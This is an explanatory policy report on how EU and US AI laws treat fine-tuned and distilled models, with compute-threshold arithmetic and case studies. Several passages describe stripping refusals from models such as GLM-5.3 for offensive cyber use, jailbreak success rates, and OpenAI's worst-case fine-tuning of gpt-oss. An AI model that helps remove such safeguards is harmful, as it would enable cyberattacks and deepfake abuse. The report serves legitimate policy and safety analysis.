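# How AI law treats fine-tuned and distilled models turned into dangerous specialist tools

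## What is a fine-tuned or distilled derivative, and how do AI laws decide whom to cover?

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York place their heaviest duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Other people can then make a derivative of such a model for a small fraction of the original cost, either by training it further (fine-tuning) or by training a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). Most derivatives are ordinary business tools, but some specialize in a hazardous field such as cyberattack or biology, and it is often unclear who is legally responsible for those.

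One such derivative appeared online in the autumn of 2026. On 14 August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced the model GLM-5.3 but withheld the files needed to run it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. On 28 August it posted the files on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. A month later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, but a US government testing centre had already published a similarly high rating of the model's cyber skills.

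By early October a user had posted a version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face with its refusals removed and advertised it for offensive cyber work. The company took it down, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The same user kept other altered models on the site, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed this one but left similar ones up.

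Suppose someone had used that file to break into a hospital's network. Z.ai built and released the model with the underlying skill. The user removed the refusals and named the purpose. Hugging Face stored the file and distributed it. Who is legally responsible for the break-in depends partly on what the user did to the model and partly on how each law measures that change.

### How people make one model from another

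A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with the user's text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's abilities depend on these weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights.

Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of general text and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved its last predictions. Fine-tuning continues that process on a much smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as typically the work of downstream firms. With a closed model, those firms upload their data to the developer's servers and pay a fee, so the developer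 may be able to see what they are training for. With an open-weight model, they use their own computers, and the developer may never learn that the derivative exists.

Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights untouched. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the downstream modifier freezes them and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies their output. sahilempire's *RedSec-7B v1.1*, a security-testing adapter on Hugging Face, takes up about 46 megabytes, while the seven-billion-parameter model beneath it needs roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That model is itself a derivative of a coding model from the Qwen family, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. Anyone assigning responsibility for the adapter's behaviour therefore has at least three makers to consider.

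Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of the example answers used in ordinary fine-tuning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It works best where a computer can easily check success, as in mathematics and programming.

Weight merging combines two or more models of the same architecture, usually derived from the same base model, by averaging their weights or applying some other rule. The aim is to keep the strengths of each model, and the process needs hardly any training.

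In distillation, the modifier trains a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of prompts. The teacher can be a closed model, because the modifier needs only its answers. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design. It need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing the two models' files would not reveal that one came from the other.

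### Removing refusals and adding capability

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes two ways that someone who modifies a model can raise its risk, by compromising its safety features or by improving its capabilities.

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. A modifier can undo that training cheaply while largely preserving the model's capabilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Some methods are closer to editing the weights than to further training. Users of such a derivative gain access to skills that the original developer had already built into the model, so a model that was poor at chemistry is still poor at it after the change, though less likely to refuse.

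These derivatives are common. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Their defenders do not regard them as weapons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that it "turns a model into an answering machine". That fairly describes many of their uses, but the risk depends on what the original model could do, and GLM-5.3 could already build working exploits.

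Adding capability means giving the model a skill that it lacked or had only weakly. WhiteRabbitNeo, the security model underneath the adapter described above, is an example. Its developers trained it to find vulnerabilities and to write code that tests whether an attacker could exploit them, SecurityWeek reported. They intended it for defenders and held that it had to be uncensored to do the job. One of them told SecurityWeek that this makes it "a dual use tool", equally open to adversaries. So a single derivative can combine both changes.

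An original developer can prepare for the loss of refusals by switching them off in its own laboratory and measuring what the model does without them. It has no comparable test for skills that someone else will add later, using data the developer has never seen. Modifiers can also overlook risks. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals, so a company that only wanted a better customer-service assistant may have made the model less safe without noticing.

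### Training compute

Most of the laws that deal with general-purpose models turn on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a common type of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

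C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The 6 arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large ones now do, P should be the number used per token.

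One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If a modifier fine-tunes that model on 100 million tokens, several hundred books' worth of text, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 100 million, or about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 1/33,000 of the original compute, which is also the ratio of the token counts, since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations.

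Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

### The thresholds in force

Two of the three thresholds come from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the Commission's reading of it. The third appears in both California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

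| Training compute | Where | Category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | EU | General-purpose AI model (indicative) | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU | Systemic-risk model (presumed) | All of the above, and also: notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |
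| More than 10^26 operations | California | Frontier model | Publish a transparency report before deployment; report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million: also publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| More than 10^26 operations | New York, from 2027 | Frontier model | Transparency and safety duties close to California's, with the heaviest again for developers above $500 million in revenue |

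Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

The two European thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^23 threshold is only the Commission's working criterion for what counts as general-purpose, and some models above it don't count while some below it do. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself, though a provider can try to rebut it. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider's location makes no difference, so a Chinese company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

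The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider releasing a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence may skip the technical documentation and the information for downstream firms, but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. This exemption no longer applies once the model counts as a systemic-risk model. The 10^25 training-compute threshold therefore matters a great deal for open-weight models that could be turned into dangerous specialist tools.

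The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Penalties in California and New York are smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York cut its much higher original penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

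### Why lawmakers chose compute, and where derivatives strain the choice

The European Commission gives mostly practical reasons for using training compute as its measure. General-purpose models have so many uses that nobody could write a complete list of the abilities that make a model count as one. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data into a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Because companies plan and reserve computing capacity in advance, they know whether they will cross a threshold before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and says that it may change its approach.

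A compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 possible cases, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models in early 2025, many of them modified versions of others. A regulator can follow a few hundred models but could hardly follow hundreds of thousands, most of which pose no danger.

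All of this assumes that whoever ends up with a highly capable model must have paid for a great deal of computation. That holds well for a model built from scratch, but the maker of a derivative spends little and inherits much of the original model's capability. Williams and colleagues cite a review of techniques for improving finished models, which found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the techniques in the review raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The review dates from 2023, covers general benchmarks, and includes methods such as better prompting alongside fine-tuning, so its figures do not carry over directly to models specialized for dangerous tasks. They still indicate that a derivative's capability can be only loosely connected to what its maker spent.

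Researchers who study compute thresholds have noticed the same weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold, which includes fine-tuning an existing model and reusing parts of existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its compute accurately, or has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay under a threshold.

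Lawmakers who want to cover derivatives therefore have to decide whether to count only the computation used to modify a model or also the computation used to train the original. If they count only the modification, nearly every derivative falls outside the law. The fine-tuning run in the example above would have to be more than 40,000 times larger to reach even the lowest threshold in the table. If they also count the original training, a student who spends an afternoon adjusting a frontier model counts as having made one, and could owe the same reports as the company that trained it.

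*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the AI Act never clearly defines a model, which leaves uncertain when an altered model becomes a new one. The Commission has filled the gap with a relative threshold, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold. Davis Polk notes that California and New York add later fine-tuning to the original training when they classify a model. But they place the duties on whoever "trained" it, a word that fits the original developer better than someone who only fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens.

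## How much training does it take to make a general model a dangerous specialist?

The computation needed to make a model dangerous depends on what the modifier wants it to do. Removing a model's refusals takes very little, as does teaching an image model to depict a particular person. Adding a skill that the original model lacks is harder. When OpenAI tried this on one of its own models in 2025, with resources that few attackers have, the model became noticeably better at biology but hardly any better at cyberattack. General models have improved a lot since, so those results may understate what the same effort would achieve today.

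### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters. The company knew it could not withdraw the weights or add safeguards once they were public, so before the release its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work.

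The researchers imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than what most outsiders have.

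The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general science questions held up. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in cybersecurity.

For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

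The biology version improved on many tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. In tests OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing and from its use of a browser, so only part of it can have been new biological skill.

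Training barely improved the cybersecurity version. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles kept out of its training, its score rose slightly, within the margin of error. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Without hints, every model in the comparison, including o3, scored zero.

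The researchers offer several explanations for why fine-tuning helped so little. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks, and a few hundred puzzles added little. An attacker could compensate by trying repeatedly, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

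OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's conclusion that neither version reached High. It also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model with no extra training came close to the fine-tuned version. OpenAI treated both findings as reasons to release the models.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but not all the study's weaknesses favour the company. It did not fine-tune the rival models, which if anything makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But a more patient attacker might have got further than the researchers, who used fairly small sets of specialist data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

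The comparison with rival models also misses risk that builds up gradually. Each new release can add little to what is already available, but a series of them can still bring open models to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### What has changed since 2025

The cybersecurity result has become outdated fastest. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Sixteen months earlier, every model had failed OpenAI's networks, most of which its researchers rated as easy. The institute and OpenAI used different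 tests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

If general weaknesses kept gpt-oss's gain small, as OpenAI said, a model without those weaknesses could benefit more from the same specialist training, or might not need it. With GLM-5.3, removing the refusals was enough. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued.

None of these scores measures harm. OpenAI's scores come from automated tests, which evaluators can run in large numbers but which are far removed from a laboratory or a live network. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two other main ways of testing for dangerous skills, which are attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour and trials of how much a model helps real people. The paper calls the field "methodologically immature" because evaluators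 often disclose little about how they test.

Scores on a widely used set of questions about hazardous biology can mislead. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should give 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They removed the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even then, the test measures knowledge of facts, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not establish that anyone could use the model to make a pathogen.

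### Models that never learned the material

Removing a model's refusals only exposes knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, therefore tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text each. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to hazardous biology, about 8% to 9% of the total under the strictest filter. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology.

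The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. This took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. The filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout the 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

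The experiment ended there, so it does not show how much training would fully restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues call their 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" and point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get. The fairly harmless research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. A law based only on computation does not account for that expense.

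The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool, although a person with that tool could have found the information anyway. None of the defences in the study held against a combination of attacks. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, such as abusive language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of cyberattacks would probably be hard to filter out because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

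OpenAI's experience suggests that milder filtering does less. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more from the training data of much smaller models, which were not competitive with others of their size. Nobody can yet be confident that their result would hold for a frontier model.

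Filtering also protected against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, a safeguard added after the main training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models performed no better on hazardous biology than before.

Developers would find it more convenient to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model, once testing has revealed it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports tests of ways to do this, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. The researchers wanted a method that would withstand deliberate retraining, work after an evaluation had found the problem, and leave useful related skills intact, but none they tested did all three. They add that changing the weights can only make recovering a skill harder, not impossible, because an attacker with enough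 computing power can always train a new model from scratch.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can transfer a great deal of ability with very little computation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its large reasoning model, R1. They were much better at mathematics than the models DeepSeek started from.

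Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, each paired with a Google model's written reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model then matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. A thousand examples could hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch, so it probably already had most of the knowledge and learned from the examples to reason at greater length before answering.

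That would also help explain why distillation sometimes fails. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful puzzle solutions from a stronger OpenAI model and saw no improvement in cybersecurity. The model's weakness was long tasks, and training on finished solutions did not fix it. Distillation can work in other hazardous fields, however. Researchers reported in January 2026 that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can increase the open model's dangerous abilities.

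Distillation can also make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained small student models, with at most 500 million parameters, on filtered data. The students learned the teacher's general ability without the unwanted skill.

### What is already in circulation

The clearest cases of harmful specialists that take little training to make are image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing them. It found 34,439 model variants labeled "Celebrity", nearly all designed to produce realistic pictures of a real, identifiable person. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake variants it examined more closely on Civitai and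 Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

Four-fifths of the "Celebrity" variants were LoRA adapters. Some makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer can have. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and tutorials, and did not train any variants or generate any images themselves. Their study therefore covers the number of tools and downloads, but not the number of victims. Still, little more is needed to cause harm with these variants, because each exists to depict a particular person, and the researchers saw no sign that the people depicted had agreed.

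The original developer's choices mattered too. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that was better than its predecessors and cheap to adapt. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted identifiable people.

For language models, the best counts are of models whose refusals have been removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models of this type that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Users published about 89 a month before November 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after a free tool automated most of the work. These figures are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the entries and no person checked its classifications.

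Most makers are hard to regulate as a group. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 of them, and 61% had published only one model. Other people had made 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, with three accounts responsible for 52% of them. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate elsewhere, so taking down an original does little once other people have copied it. A few makers are easier to find. The company Venice.ai, for example, commissioned a model with fewer refusals for its own commercial service, and users then copied it 73 times.

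About 41% of the entries are small models, with between three and eight billion parameters. A model with eight billion would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, far more than developers normally use. The original developers of these small models are therefore unlikely to have had the duties that come with a systemic-risk model.

Counts of "uncensored" models can also include models that nobody has modified. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, counting any model without proper safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral AI had released without safeguards. When someone misuses a model like that, there may be no downstream modifier to hold responsible.

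A dangerous application does not need a specialist model either. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models that do not refuse requests. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In the hacking tools it examined, the harmful part came from the instructions and software developers had put around the model, not from further training.

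Reports of actual attacks support the same conclusion. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, described the NCSC's findings on 24 November. Since September, attackers had increasingly used programs, originally built for security testing, that let an AI model plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. The agency said attackers ran them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. It did not mention specially trained models, and it said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. Some of the attackers may have used models with their refusals removed, but the agency's account does not show how many.

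### What each modification cost

OpenAI's imagined adversary would spend far more than the other modifiers. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A budget of $1 million, the smallest seven-figure sum, would buy 500,000 hours, or 24% of the original training. About $1.4 million would buy a third, the point at which the Commission's test would make a modifier a provider. These sums reflect the budget OpenAI assumed, and the experiment itself may have cost less.

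The other modifications in the table are far below that level. The reported $1,200 for modifying GLM-5.3 would be 1% of the original cost only if Z.ai had trained the model for $120,000, which is implausible for a model of its ability. The share for s1 uses an estimate of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training the Qwen model, based on its 32.5 billion parameters and about 18 trillion training tokens. That share excludes the computation used for the Google model that supplied the answers.

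| Modification | Cost of the modification | Original training | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 | About $1,200 | Probably millions of dollars (estimate) | Far below 1% (estimate) | Few refusals; existing cyber skills available |
| Adapting an image model to depict one person | As few as 20 images and 15 minutes on one graphics card (makers' and tutorials' figures) | A large image model such as Flux | Far below 1% (estimate) | Realistic images of that person |
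| Distilling reasoning into a Qwen model (s1) | About 7 H100-hours | About 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP (estimate) | Below 0.001% (estimate) | Much better at competition mathematics |
| Training a filtered model on hazardous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens; about 34 chip-hours | 550 billion tokens | 0.055% (calculated from tokens) | Filtered model largely resisted |
| Worst-case training of gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Seven-figure dollar budget (assumed, not actual spending) | 2.1 million H100-hours | 24% or more (estimate, at $2 an hour) | Refusals near 0%; better at biology; little change in cybersecurity |

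## When does the EU treat someone who modifies a model as its provider?

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, it looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that threshold is about 700,000 H100 GPU-hours. Few modifiers use nearly that much compute, though the American software company Cursor appears to have done so in 2026 with a coding model built on a Chinese one.

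### What the Act leaves open

Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, mentions that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, the duties of someone who modifies a model should cover only the modification. But the Act contains no rule on how large a change must be before the modifier has any duties. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, adds that the Act does not settle who is responsible for compliance once somebody has fine-tuned a model.

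The AI Act has only one role for people who make general-purpose models, that of provider. Someone who modifies a model is therefore either the provider of the result or has no duties under the rules for models. In its online answers to companies' questions, the European Commission contrasts this single role with the rules for AI systems, the finished products built around models, which have separate roles for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A modifier that builds the model into a product may still have duties under those rules.

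The Commission filled the gap in section 3.2 (paragraphs 60 to 71) of its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it has said that it will follow its own interpretation in enforcing them. Some cross-references in the guidelines are slightly wrong. For instance, paragraph 63, which contains the one-third criterion, refers readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the explanation is in paragraph 118.

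The European Commission probably has not revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from 30 July, gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026. But everything the note describes is already in the 2025 text, and 18 July is the anniversary of the original publication. In spring 2026 the download page for the guidelines still showed only the 2025 date, and the Commission's online answers repeated the one-third test unchanged.

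### The one-third test

The European Commission started from ordinary product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission concluded that someone who modifies a model should become its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

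Modifiers would struggle to measure any of these, so paragraph 63 gives them a number to check. The modifier counts as a provider when

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

A modification exactly at the one-third threshold makes up a quarter of the finished model's total compute, because the threshold is measured against the original model's compute alone.

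The Commission calls this criterion "indicative", so exceeding the threshold is a sign of a significant change, not the definition of one. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, likewise describes the significant change as "the core materiality test" and the fraction as a rule of thumb. On that reading, a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could also make someone a provider. The guidelines give no example of this, but they don't rule it out, and they say the Commission will always need to assess individual cases. They expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the 10^23 threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but section 3.2, which covers modifiers, has no matching paragraph. The Commission's General FAQ is more categorical. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than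 a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier below that threshold can therefore expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, although a court might disagree.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify each of a provider's duties. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need documentation of its new properties. The modifier has probably added a lot of data, so the copyright rules become relevant. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. The guidelines cite no experiments to support the figure of one third.

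The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because a fixed threshold is harder on people who modify large models. In April, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed thresholds. It would have presumed that modifiers were providers if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the duties that come with a systemic-risk model. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for one with 400 billion, so only the person modifying the larger model would have been presumed a provider. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is then whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

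In the draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, also assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. In the final text, the Commission says only that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

### A worked example

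OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b contains enough information to estimate where the line falls. The training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The Commission's hardware method also needs the chips' peak speed and the share of it achieved. In its own example with H100 chips, the European Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second and 50%. Multiplying these by the chip time in seconds gives

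2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute of gpt-oss-120b is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would not presume that it is a systemic-risk model. Someone who modifies it would become a provider if the modification used more than a third of the model's training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 6 × 5.1 billion × 1 billion, or about 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than 0.001% of the original training compute, and a single chip could do it in about 17 hours at the same efficiency.

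If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a replacement threshold equal to a third of the relevant general threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. The second figure would apply to gpt-oss-120b, and it is about 37 times lower than the threshold calculated from that model's actual training compute.

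| For gpt-oss-120b | FLOP | H100-hours at 50% | Tokens | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | About 120 trillion (implied) | 100% |
| One-third line | 1.2 × 10^24 | 700,000 | About 41 trillion | 33% |
| Fallback line if the original compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 19,000 | About 1.1 trillion | 0.9% |
| Fixed line in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | About 1,700 | About 100 billion | 0.08% |
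| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^19 | About 17 | 1 billion | 0.0008% |

OpenAI published the chip hours, so nobody who modifies this model needs the fallback. Had it published nothing, a modifier could have become a provider after adding less than 1% to the original compute. An original developer that discloses little therefore makes things harder for the people who build on its model. This is also true of systemic-risk models above the threshold. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, for example, the fallback line is a tenth of the true one. A modifier also needs to know at least whether the original is a systemic-risk model, since the two fallback lines differ by a factor of 100.

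The estimate of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is probably too high. It implies that OpenAI trained the model on about 120 trillion tokens, but OpenAI mentions only "trillions", and the largest number among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the original training would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the line would be near 3.7 × 10^23. The chips would then have run at about 15% of their peak speed, and models that use a small part of their parameters at a time tend to use chips inefficiently. Someone who trains the model on a billion more tokens would still use less than 0.003% of the original compute. But someone close to the line could be a provider under one of the Commission's accepted methods and not under the other. The figure in chip hours is more reliable, as long as the modifier's chips run about as efficiently as OpenAI's did.

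### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. If the company releases the result under a genuinely free and open-source licence, it only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. None of these duties requires the provider to assess or reduce any danger its changes create.

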